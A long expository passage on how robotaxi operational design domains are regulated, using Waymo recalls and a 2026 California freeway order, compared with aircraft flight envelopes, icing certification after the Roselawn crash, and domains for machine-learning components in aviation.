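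Waiting is the wrong response when the officer wants the car to move. She may be clearing a path for an ambulance, which the car would delay by stopping to ask for advice. Hogan describes a case in which the police send a robotaxi down a detour that leads onto a highway where it isn't allowed to go. The car would have to leave its domain to avoid blocking the detour for everyone behind it. SAE International accepts that a Level 4 vehicle may run outside its domain for a while on the way to a safe stop. A company could extend that allowance to an officer's direct order, at low speed and only as far as the first place to pull over, but it would have to test its cars on the highways it has excluded.

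## Restricting and enforcing the domain

A police officer can order one robotaxi off its approved roads for a few minutes, and a regulator can remove every freeway in a state from a company's domain until further notice, as California did to Waymo in November 2026. In the United States, the company sets the domain and public agencies mostly step in afterwards, through state permits and federal recalls. European countries require more approval beforehand.

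### California's permits

California's current rules for putting automated vehicles into service date from April 2026. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* lets the manufacturer define the domain. The manufacturer also lists common conditions, such as bad weather, in which its vehicles can't drive reliably, and explains how a vehicle recognizes those conditions and responds. It certifies that its vehicles "are designed to be incapable of operating in the autonomous mode" outside the domain. Local authorities receive the domain, the operating hours and a list of every public road the vehicles will use. Whoever completes these documents signs them under penalty of perjury.

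The certification is hard to reconcile with a police detour onto an excluded highway. The rules for heavy trucks address detours directly. Remote staff must follow directions from police and road crews, and a truck that may be too tall or heavy for the detour must park legally until someone has checked the route. The state also sets part of a truck's domain itself by restricting trucks to specified routes and barring them from most local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less.

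To get a permit, the maker of an ordinary car must describe its safety case and log 50,000 test miles across the intended domain. If closed lanes make up 0.02 percent of driving, as in the earlier example, only about ten of those miles would be past closed lanes. Nearly all the evidence about rare conditions therefore has to come from the safety case. The DMV approves the application once it is satisfied that the vehicles pose no "unreasonable risk". Inside Global Tech points out that the rules don't define this term.

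A company needs new approval and another 25,000 test miles before it adds an area or a type of road, drops a declared restriction, changes its hours, adds a vehicle model or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. Raising the top speed from 45 to 60 mph on the same type of road needs no approval, although it lengthens the braking distance by 78 percent. New software isn't on the list, so a company may change its driving software the month after the DMV approves a domain. The company needs separate permission from the California Public Utilities Commission to charge fares, and CPUC (2026) approved one Waymo filing on August 14, 198 days after the company first submitted it.

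Restrictions can come much faster. The California DMV normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard". It can reduce the fleet, the area, the road types, the permitted weather or the hours, or require a person on board. The DMV presented these targeted limits in April as part of a broader set of enforcement tools. After the Cruise dragging crash in 2023, it had suspended the company's driverless operation entirely. According to the California State Assembly, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

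A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate restriction, and the DMV must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or an employee the director appoints, so the first appeal goes to the agency that imposed the restriction.

### Recalls that change where a car may drive

No federal agency approves a domain in advance. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and must recall any that turn out to have a safety defect. Lawmakers designed this system for parts such as brakes and fuel tanks, but Waymo's recalls apply it to the domain.

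According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, the flood recall covers driving systems as they were "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". Those changes were to maps and weather controls, so a car could have had the same sensors and driving software on April 19 and April 21 and been covered by the recall only on the first date. The filing in effect treats the approved scope of operation as part of the product. Asked on the form how it had corrected the problem in newly built vehicles, Waymo answered that they "operate using the latest scope of operation".

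NHTSA did not consider the matter closed when Waymo narrowed the domain, and it headed its reply "Remedy Not Supplied". But Waymo had described the restriction as an interim remedy, so the agency did not have to decide whether a narrower domain could be a permanent one. It probably could, if the company showed that the restriction reliably kept cars away from the hazard. A map can reliably keep cars off a particular road, but a flood restriction depends on how accurate the forecast that triggers it is.

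Waymo also began its first recall over closed freeway lanes by narrowing its vehicles' scope of operation. In June, it again told NHTSA that new vehicles used the latest scope of operation. In its amended filing, it instead said that they "receive the latest software release", because new software had replaced the restriction as the remedy.

Recalls also affect state permits. A manufacturer must send the California DMV a copy of each defect report on the day it files with NHTSA, and the DMV may immediately suspend vehicles whose driving system is under an open recall. The November recall for closed lanes covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, as Rivers reports, and had no final remedy. Read literally, the rule would have let the DMV take Waymo's whole California fleet off the road. Limiting the order to freeways was more proportionate. Using the full power often would also give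 companies a reason to delay recalls.

### Approval in the EU, the UK and the UN

In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles, adopted in 2022, covers vehicles that drive within a predefined area, on a predefined route between two hubs or in a parking facility. The manufacturer describes the domain and the authority tests the vehicle against it. The EU has since issued guidance on both the tests and the domain.

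The regulation leaves member states free to regulate automated traffic and local transport services, so approval of a vehicle does not determine where it may drive. Under a 2021 law in Germany, where Waymo plans to operate in Munich, a federal authority approves the vehicle and the responsible authority under state law approves the operating area.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorizes vehicles for particular locations and circumstances, and a named company is answerable for how they drive. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027, with a permit scheme for passenger services in the interim, starting in spring 2026.

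UN regulations set part of the domain themselves. The Level 3 regulation limits lane-keeping systems to certain roads and speeds, regardless of what the manufacturer declares. A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems was scheduled for a vote in June 2026. The United States does not take part in the UN system of mutual approvals, so these rules apply to American robotaxi companies only when they operate abroad.

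Advance approval requires someone outside the company to read the domain's definition before the first passenger rides. It might not have caught Waymo's trouble with closed lanes, which appeared in service and returned after a fix.

### The freeway order of November 11, 2026

On November 11, the California DMV changed Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing to bar its driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order does not affect service on surface streets. The department found that driverless freeway operation posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Most of the public learned of the order on November 17.

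KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the order came after three cars entered a closure on US 101 near Burlingame, and that the traffic break on Interstate 280 "also contributed".

The order will not end until Waymo shows that its corrective measures work. According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, the evidence must cover construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations" within the domain, a wider range than the failures behind the order. The DMV set no timetable or maximum failure rate.

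The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets "to evaluate our performance". Aguilar Prieto reports that the halt affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the Bay Area and Los Angeles County. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, writes that the halt came days after the DMV's finding. If so, Waymo's cars in Phoenix, Miami and Austin may have kept using freeways for several days after California had judged them a hazard on freeways.

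Waymo can still collect freeway miles because it will keep testing with a trained specialist in the car, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The restriction was apparently still in place at the start of December, since *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported on November 28 that the cars were still off freeways and had no final fix.

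### How long each restriction took

This comparison uses dates from Waymo's filings and the DMV's order. The fall entries appear twice because the result depends on when the count starts.

| Events in 2026 | First event | First restriction | Who imposed it | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, San Antonio | April 20 | April 20 | Waymo | 0 |
| Freeway closures, Phoenix | April 11 | April 20 or later | Waymo | 9 or more |
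| Freeway closures, Bay Area | May 18 | May 19 | Waymo | 1 |
| Freeway closures, fall, from the first listed entry | October 1 | November 11 | California DMV | 41 |
| Freeway closures, fall, from the US 101 entries | November 9 | November 11 | California DMV | 2 |

Waymo's software update of November 6, meant to reduce exposure to closed lanes, might count as a restriction. That would shorten the 41 days to 36 and make Waymo the first to act. The May decision may also have been based on more than the seven cars from the day before. According to the filing, as quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, Waymo's committee considered "these and other events".

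Lifting a restriction took much longer than imposing one. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on June 25, but passengers seem to have waited until late July, when *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported that the service was resuming. That was about ten weeks after the May halt and nine weeks before the first entry in October.

### Redrawing the boundary after a crash

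Because the company writes the domain, it could in principle exclude fog the day after a crash in fog and then describe the crash as outside the domain. Adding the exclusion is often the right thing to do. Waymo's flood restriction was such a change, and it came within hours.

The second part is a weak defense in California. The permit file shows which domain was in force on the day of the crash, and the company has certified that its vehicles can't drive themselves outside it. A company that says the crash happened outside its domain is close to admitting that its certification was wrong. At best, it can say that the car was on its way to a safe stop when conditions changed, a claim that can be checked against the car's data.

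Narrowing the domain doesn't exempt a company from recall law either. Waymo narrowed its operating scope on the day of the flood and still filed a defect report about how its cars had behaved beforehand.

Redrawing the domain can also distort a fleet's crash statistics. Suppose a fleet has ten crashes in a million miles, four of them in the 20,000 miles it drove in fog. If the company excludes fog and recalculates its record, six crashes remain over 980,000 miles, and the rate falls from 10 to 6.1 per million miles with no change to the software. The lower rate is a fair forecast if the cars stay out of fog, but it is false as a description of the fleet's past. Companies should count each crash under the domain in force that day, including crashes that happen while a car is leaving the domain.

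### Vague limits

If one company excludes rain above 2.5 mm/h, another excludes "severe weather", and both have a crash in rain of 4 mm/h, the first has clearly broken its own limit, but the second can argue about what "severe" means. Only a statement that could turn out to be false carries a risk of perjury, so a developer worried about liability has some reason to choose the vaguer wording.

Companies also have an incentive to state exclusions clearly. Anything a company doesn't clearly exclude may count as inside its domain, where it has certified that its cars are designed to detect and respond to whatever they meet as traffic law requires. A vague exclusion could therefore leave it responsible for more. Whether this outweighs the incentive to be vague depends on whether unclear exclusions are interpreted in the company's favor, which the rules don't settle in general terms. They do require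 companies to explain how a car identifies bad weather, which makes it harder to be entirely vague.

Regulators could reverse the incentive by treating a limit as absent if nobody can measure whether it holds. The crash in 4 mm/h of rain would then fall inside the second company's domain, which would give the company a good reason to add a number. Regulators could apply the same standard to their own wording, since "other roadway situations" is no easier to measure than "severe weather".

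### Quick restrictions and repeated failures

To developers, the first three rows of the table show the system working. Waymo found a problem, took its cars out of the conditions that caused it, and reported the defect to NHTSA weeks later. In two cases it withdrew the cars within a day of the events. Tesla's Autopilot recall, by contrast, came seven years after the Williston crash and still left Autosteer available off the freeway. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the entries on US 101 and, in Potter's account, called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". If regulators answered every voluntary pause with a ban, companies might be less willing to pause.

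In 40 days, 11 Waymo cars entered closed lanes. Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, so it gave nearly three million in that time, which works out to one entry per 260,000 rides. That rate understates how often the failure happened on freeway rides, because most of Waymo's cities had no freeway service and many rides elsewhere never used a freeway. The company's published safety record is little help, because its comparison with human drivers leaves freeways out. The people most at risk were road workers, who hadn't chosen to ride.

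Critics of Waymo can point out that its cars entered closed lanes after each restriction, in May, four weeks after the April review began, and again in the fall, after a software remedy had reached every car. The DMV based its order on this recurrence. A fast restriction limits the harm from a fault, but it does not show that the company's tests can find the fault. A company that has to keep restricting itself for the same reason has probably tested its fixes too narrowly.

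The fall entries also weaken the developers' argument. In May, seven cars drove through the cones in one day, and Waymo pulled back the next day. In October and early November, eight entries occurred over five weeks, and the cars stayed on the freeways until the state intervened. Waymo's process may respond better to clustered entries than to scattered ones, although the scattered ones put cars among workers just as often.

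Voluntary restriction should be the first response because the company can act faster than anyone else. Deciding when to end it is harder. According to the federal record, Waymo imposed the spring restrictions itself and chose when to lift them. Under the November order, the DMV must be satisfied that the fix works before driverless cars return to California's freeways, the first time anyone outside the company will make that judgment. Waymo can decide for itself when to resume freeway driving in Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

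## Flight envelopes and icing limits in aviation

A robotaxi company that voluntarily stops driving on freeways can choose when to return. An aircraft manufacturer has much less freedom. It must prove its airplane's limits to a regulator before selling the airplane, and some of the proof covers conditions beyond those in which airline pilots are allowed to fly.

### Speed, load and the factor of 1.5

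A flight envelope is the range of speeds, loads and altitudes within which regulators have certified an aircraft to fly. Engineers draw part of it as a diagram of load factor against airspeed. The load factor is the lift divided by the airplane's weight, so it is 1, or 1 g, in level flight and higher in a turn or a pull-up. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope* requires the airplane to meet strength requirements at every combination of airspeed and load factor on or inside the diagram's boundary.

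The top of the diagram depends on the airplane's weight. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, designers of a transport airplane must allow for a load factor of at least 2.1 + 24,000/(W + 10,000), where W is the maximum takeoff weight in pounds. The required load factor is never below 2.5 or above 3.8. For an airplane of 48,000 pounds, about the weight of a twin-propeller regional airliner, the formula gives 2.51.

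This is the limit load, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) defines as the greatest load expected in service. The structure must carry it without harmful permanent bending. Designers multiply it by a safety factor of 1.5 to get the ultimate load, here 3.77 g, which the structure must hold for at least three seconds without breaking.

The left boundary of the diagram is the stall, where air stops following the wing's upper surface and the wing loses much of its lift. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of the speed. If the airplane stalls at 110 knots in level flight, it can therefore pull at most (150/110)², or 1.86 g, at 150 knots, and a pilot who pulls harder will stall the wing before overloading it. At 110 × √2.51, or 174 knots, the wing can just reach the limit load of 2.51 g. At 220 knots it could produce 4 g, which is more than the ultimate load, so the pilot or a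 computer has to limit the load.

On the right side of the envelope, the rules require a gap between the design cruising speed and the design dive speed, which the structure must withstand. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Design airspeeds* lets designers meet this requirement by keeping the cruising speed at or below 80 percent of the dive speed, so an airplane with a cruising speed of 260 knots needs a dive speed of at least 325 knots. Designers who want a smaller gap have to calculate the speed gained if something pushes the nose down, the airplane flies for 20 seconds on a path 7.5 degrees lower, and the pilot then pulls up at 1.5 g. Gravity adds about 1.3 m/s every second on that path, or up to about 50 knots in all, though rising drag reduces the gain. The gap must also allow for gusts, instrument errors and production differences between airplanes.

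Test pilots fly airplanes faster than the airlines' operating limit. Under the 2010 rules, they must show that an airplane out of trim at its highest demonstrated speed can still pull out at 1.5 g with no more than 125 pounds of force on the controls.

### Limits in the cockpit

Airline pilots work with a narrower set of limits, which appear in the regulator-approved flight manual and on their instruments. On some airplanes, computers also enforce part of the envelope. The Airbus A320's flight control software, for example, normally keeps the load below 2.5 g however hard the pilot pulls back on the sidestick.

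Aircraft manufacturers can meet less demanding design requirements when they build in enforcement of a limit. Designers may use lower load factors than the formula gives if the airplane's design makes it impossible to exceed them. At high altitude, the gap between cruising and diving speeds must normally be at least 7 percent of the speed of sound, but manufacturers can reduce it to 5 percent with an analysis that includes automatic systems. Tesla let drivers switch on Autopilot away from freeways. It would have gained nothing comparable by blocking Autopilot there, and NHTSA did not require it to.

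Pilots can stay within a speed limit because the airplane constantly measures its speed. Icing limits are harder to follow because pilots can see ice forming but cannot measure the cloud that produces it. Icing limits are therefore the closest precedent for a robotaxi's weather limits.

### The icing envelope

Clouds often contain drops of water that are still liquid below 0°C and freeze when an airplane hits them. The ice changes the shape of the wing, which adds drag and reduces lift. Since 1964, Appendix C to Part 25 of the federal aviation rules has defined the icing conditions that designers of transport airplanes must plan for.

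The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix C to Part 25* (2016) defines its main category, continuous maximum icing, by the amount of liquid water in the air, the drop size and the temperature. This category represents layer clouds. Its water figures apply to a stretch of cloud 17.4 nautical miles (about 32 km) long, and its largest average drop size is 40 microns (0.04 mm). A separate category, for towering clouds that hold more water, uses a distance of 2.6 nautical miles.

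Jeck (2002), in *Icing Design Envelopes (14 CFR Parts 25 and 29, Appendix C)*, says the water figures are meant to be "probable maximum" values at the 99 percent level. He calls the two distances arbitrary. They suited the researchers at NACA, NASA's predecessor, because most of their instruments averaged over roughly 10 and 3 miles. A correction factor covers other distances. In Jeck's example, a layer cloud at −10°C with 15-micron drops contains up to 0.6 grams of water per cubic meter over the standard distance. Over 100 nautical miles the factor is 0.46, and the expected maximum average falls to 0.28 grams. Because the envelope specifies the averaging distance in advance, it avoids the kind of dispute the two lawyers had over how to average the robotaxi's ten-minute shower.

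The numbers in the icing envelope come from hundreds of hours of research flights in the late 1940s and early 1950s. According to NTSB's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control* (1996), a report on the crash of an ATR 72 near Roselawn, Indiana, the envelope's category for layer clouds roughly matches what the flights found in the eastern United States, where drops with a one-in-a-thousand probability averaged 46 microns. On the Pacific coast, the equivalent figure was 78 microns. The envelope for the whole country thus reflected the layer clouds of one region, much as Waymo's early record reflected Phoenix.

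Appendix C does not include freezing rain, although a 1949 NACA paper proposed a design condition for it, with drops one millimeter across over 100 miles. The paper's figures were calculated because the one flight that had encountered freezing rain produced no usable measurements.

### Roselawn

On October 31, 1994, American Eagle flight 4184, an ATR 72 from Indianapolis, circled at 10,000 feet while waiting to approach Chicago. Controllers extended the wait several times, to a total of 39 minutes. At times the airplane flew through freezing drizzle, with drops that the NTSB estimated at more than 100 microns, and some as large as 2,000. A 100-micron drop has about 16 times the mass of a 40-micron drop, so the air flowing around the wing diverts it less and it strikes farther back.

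The ATR 72 has rubber boots along the front edge of its wings that inflate to crack off ice. The boots were wide enough for the drops in Appendix C, but the Federal Aviation Administration's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212* describes how the drizzle froze behind them. When the boots shed the ice at the front, a ridge remained ahead of the ailerons, the hinged panels near the wingtips that roll the airplane.

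The pilots had extended the flaps while they waited, which lowered the nose and probably let ice form farther back on the upper surface of the wing. As they descended toward 8,000 feet, a warning sounded because the airplane was too fast for that flap setting, and they retracted the flaps. The autopilot then raised the nose to hold the rate of descent. When the wing's angle to the oncoming air passed 5 degrees, the airflow separated from the wing behind the ridge of ice. Air normally pushes ailerons back toward the middle, but it drove these to full deflection.

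The autopilot disconnected and the airplane rolled 77 degrees to the right. The pilots had begun to level it when it rolled right again, this time through more than a complete turn. In the dive it reached 375 knots, about 115 knots above its maximum operating speed. The crew pulled up as the ground appeared, and the outer wings broke off at about 3.7 g. All 68 people on board died.

At that load, the wings had held roughly what the strength rules require for an airplane of that weight. The NTSB also found no evidence that the airplane was improperly certified for icing. It had met the certification limits, but they did not cover the drizzle.

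### Why the crew could not tell

The pilots knew they were in ice, having switched on the boots 16 minutes before the first roll and twice remarked on the ice afterward. But no instrument showed drop size, and their training had not taught them how to recognize that they had left the certified conditions. The ice they could see probably looked harmless. The autopilot may have hidden changes in how the controls felt, and the stall warning did not sound. ATR had set that warning to go off before the ailerons became unstable, but the ridge of ice made them unstable at a smaller angle of attack than the warning was set for.

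The manual for the smaller ATR 42 included the line "Operation in freezing rain must be avoided", but the ATR 72's manual did not. An ATR executive called the omission unintentional. According to the FAA, many pilots believed that an airplane certified for icing could fly in any icing. Robotaxi passengers could similarly assume that a "Level 4" vehicle can drive in any conditions.

Air warm enough to stop the icing lay 2,000 to 3,000 feet below the holding pattern. Controllers testified that they would have rerouted any pilot who expressed concern, but the crew had no reason to ask.

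Five ATR 42s had roll problems in severe icing between 1988 and January 1994, but the NTSB and the FAA disagreed over whether those incidents made the Roselawn crash foreseeable. The NTSB's press release on its findings, *Failures of Aircraft Maker, French and American Civil Aviation Authorities* (1996), blamed ATR and the French and American regulators. French investigators put more weight on the crew's procedures and distractions. After petitions from several parties, the NTSB reworded the probable cause to focus on the ice ridge, the oversized drops and the airplane's susceptibility to them.

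The certification tests had also stayed well inside the envelope, leaving out the near-freezing temperatures at its edge, where water can run back along the wing before it freezes. In December 1994, ATR flew an airplane behind a tanker spraying water, and ice formed behind the deicing boots at an average drop size of 57 microns. If the icing rules had used the same safety factor of 1.5 as the strength rules, designers would have had to test at 60 microns and would probably have seen that ice before any airline bought the airplane. They might still have needed luck to discover what the ice did to the ailerons. The measurements were also rough. Two accepted ways of calculating drop size and water content from the same data differed by as much as a factor of two.

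### Visual cues and orders to leave

A week after the crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to keep ATRs out of known icing until tests showed that they handled safely. ATR fitted wider de-icing boots. The FAA issued airworthiness directives, which are binding orders, for all airplanes with inflatable boots and unpowered roll controls.

Pilots couldn't measure the drops, so the directives had them watch for signs of large ones: ice in places that don't normally collect it, ice on the wing behind the boots, and ice farther back than usual on the propeller's nose cone. Crews who saw any of these had to stop using the autopilot and leave the area, avoiding abrupt maneuvers. The directives also barred crews from holding in icing with the flaps extended, and advised those who had already extended the flaps to leave them out until the ice was gone.

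A robotaxi can watch for effects in the same way, such as by treating a slipping wheel as evidence of ice. But an effect appears only after the vehicle has been in the hazard for a while, so it has to stay controllable during the delay. The directives relied on the ATR still having enough margin when a pilot noticed the ice, and nobody had tested that across the full range of conditions. The NTSB therefore remained concerned even after the changes.

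### Appendix O

Changing the envelope itself took much longer. The NTSB had asked the FAA in 1981 to add freezing rain. The FAA replied in 1982 that it already evaluated airplanes against "the full icing envelope expected in nature", by which it meant Appendix C. After Roselawn, the FAA gave the problem to an advisory committee in a notice of December 1997, according to its *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase* (2014). It proposed a rule in June 2010 and published the final version on November 4, 2014, 20 years after the crash.

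The rule added a second envelope, *Appendix O to Part 25* of the Code of Federal Regulations. It covers freezing drizzle, with maximum drop sizes of 100 to 500 microns, at altitudes up to 22,000 feet, and freezing rain, with larger drops, up to 12,000 feet. The FAA kept the standard distance of 17.4 nautical miles because designers were used to it. Over 100 nautical miles, however, the expected water content falls only to 84 percent of the standard value, compared with 46 percent in Appendix C.

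The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supercooled large drop icing conditions* (2022) lets manufacturers choose among three ways to comply. Each has a counterpart in how a robotaxi handles snow.

| Option for the airplane | What the manufacturer has to show | Robotaxi counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and leave | The airplane has a means of detecting Appendix O conditions and can fly safely until it is out of all icing | Snow is outside the domain, but the car detects it and reaches a safe stop |
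| Operate in part | The same, for conditions beyond the part the manufacturer selects | Dustings are inside the domain and deep snow is outside |
| Operate throughout | The airplane flies safely in all Appendix O conditions | All snow is inside the domain |

The "detect and leave" option is demanding because the rule specifies how much ice the airplane must carry while leaving. Designers start with the ice from ordinary icing, then add what builds up before detection and during the next two minutes, while the crew talks to controllers and begins to leave. They also add the ice from then crossing a full-length cloud of the worst Appendix O conditions and another of Appendix C conditions. Each cloud takes 5.8 minutes to cross at 180 knots, so the airplane must remain safe for nearly 14 minutes after detection as ice keeps building up. In holding patterns, the rule caps total exposure at 45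 minutes.

One commenter objected that pilots would have to make a scientific finding about drop sizes. The FAA answered that they wouldn't, because the manufacturer must prove during certification that pilots can tell when they have left the approved conditions. The Roselawn crew did not have this protection.

The requirement covers only airplanes that weigh less than 60,000 pounds or have unpowered controls, because larger ones had no record of accidents in such drops and the FAA calculated that including them would cost more than it saved. Several regulators and manufacturers objected that the size of the wing and control surfaces matters more than weight. The FAA agreed that size matters but kept the weight limit, and it reserved the right to impose special conditions on unusual designs.

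Testing is the rule's weak point. The FAA conceded that few validated tools existed for freezing rain and that compliance would depend partly on engineering judgment. The rule makes test flights in natural freezing rain optional because it is too rare to find on demand. *Research Needs for Appendix O Supercooled Large Drop Icing*, by Hood and Douglas of Boeing, reports that manufacturers still lack validated tools and rely on exceptions or on comparisons with earlier aircraft. Those comparisons don't work for new kinds of airplane. A robotaxi company that relies on miles driven with older equipment has a similar but milder problem.

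### Airplanes and robotaxis step by step

| Step | Transport airplane | American robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the limit | The regulator defines the icing conditions and the strength formula; the manufacturer chooses speeds and weights | The company defines the domain |
| Proof beyond the limit | 1.5 times the limit load, dives above operating speed, ice collected while leaving | The company's own argument about domain exits |
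| Noticing the edge | Instruments, trained pilots and approved cues | Software, maps, forecasts and remote staff |
| Leaving | A new altitude or route, with a controller's help | Pulling over, or stopping in the lane |
| Changing the limit | 20 years from Roselawn to Appendix O | The same day, after the San Antonio flood |

A shared envelope lets a regulator hold every manufacturer to the same conditions, but it also leaves the same gap for all of them. No airplane certified before Appendix O had to be shown to fly safely in freezing drizzle. Robotaxi companies draw their own boundaries and may each overlook something different. There is also no standard set of lane closures that outsiders could use to compare their cars. Road agencies could build one by NACA's method, recording several thousand real closures and selecting the layouts at the 99th percentile for cone spacing, blocked views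 and traffic.

Appendix O is a better model for the robotaxi's rain limit than aviation's fixed margins, though the margins are the easiest feature to copy. A factor of 1.5 would raise the test from 2.5 to only 3.75 mm/h, while the earlier downpour fell at 12 mm/h. Under the Appendix O approach, the company would work out how bad conditions could get between detection and a safe stop, and then test the car in those conditions. For the flooded underpass, it would have to prove that a car can still stop or back out if it notices the water late.

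The last row of the table makes the robotaxi look better than a fair comparison would. Waymo's restriction after the flood applied only to Waymo, whereas Appendix O applies to every manufacturer seeking certification for an airplane of the relevant type, including those that have never had a crash. Aviation regulators can also act quickly when they only have to restrict the use of one model. They were slow to decide what every future design must withstand, even though they had received a written recommendation to do so 13 years before Roselawn.

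### Where the comparison fails

Airline pilots train on their particular airplane, and the visual cues of icing work because someone in the cockpit can look at the wing. An empty robotaxi has to detect its cues with the same sensors that the weather may be degrading, but it can stop. An airplane that reaches the edge of its envelope must keep flying in whatever conditions it meets there, which is why its designers have to prove so much about how it can get out of them.

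Clouds don't react to an airplane, and controllers normally keep other aircraft miles away, whereas a robotaxi shares the road with drivers who cut in, crews who move cones and officers who wave it through red lights. The icing envelopes use only a few measurable quantities, such as temperature, altitude, water content, drop size and distance, while 40 road attributes can be paired in 780 ways.

Strength tests also rely on the fact that a wing that holds 3.77 g in an upward pull will hold 3 g in the same pull, so a test at the corner of the diagram covers many milder cases. Learned software lacks this property, so a car that gets past a difficult closure with 30 cones may still drive into an easier one with ten. Icing falls between the two because the heaviest ice isn't always the most dangerous, and the rules therefore require designers to search for the most critical ice shape in each phase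 of flight.

### Domains for machine learning in aircraft

Aviation regulators have borrowed the operational design domain from the car industry. Dario and colleagues quote the definition used by EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator. It closely follows the wording for cars but refers to "a given AI/ML constituent". The domain applies to one component, such as a program that finds the runway in a camera image, while the airplane keeps its own certified limits.

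Some limits on such a component are as easy to check as airspeed. On a standard 3-degree approach, an airplane 3 km from its touchdown point should be about 157 m above it, and instruments can confirm this without the camera. Limits on the image are much harder to write. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task, which makes it hardest to write a domain for the components that most need one. They describe an attempt to address this problem for runway detection, in which researchers translated limits on the approach into properties of the image and checked whether a set of training pictures covered them.

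EASA recommends that engineers first specify a domain and then collect training data that represents it. It also sees a need for monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs, but these are still weak. In the runway experiment described earlier, three kinds of monitor together caught only about half the errors.

An airplane can keep flying in conditions outside the narrower domain of one of its components. If fog or glare puts the runway detector outside its domain, the pilots can switch to another landing aid or climb away and try again, while staying within the flight envelope. A robotaxi whose cameras become unreliable may still have lidar and radar, but it usually has to slow down or stop.
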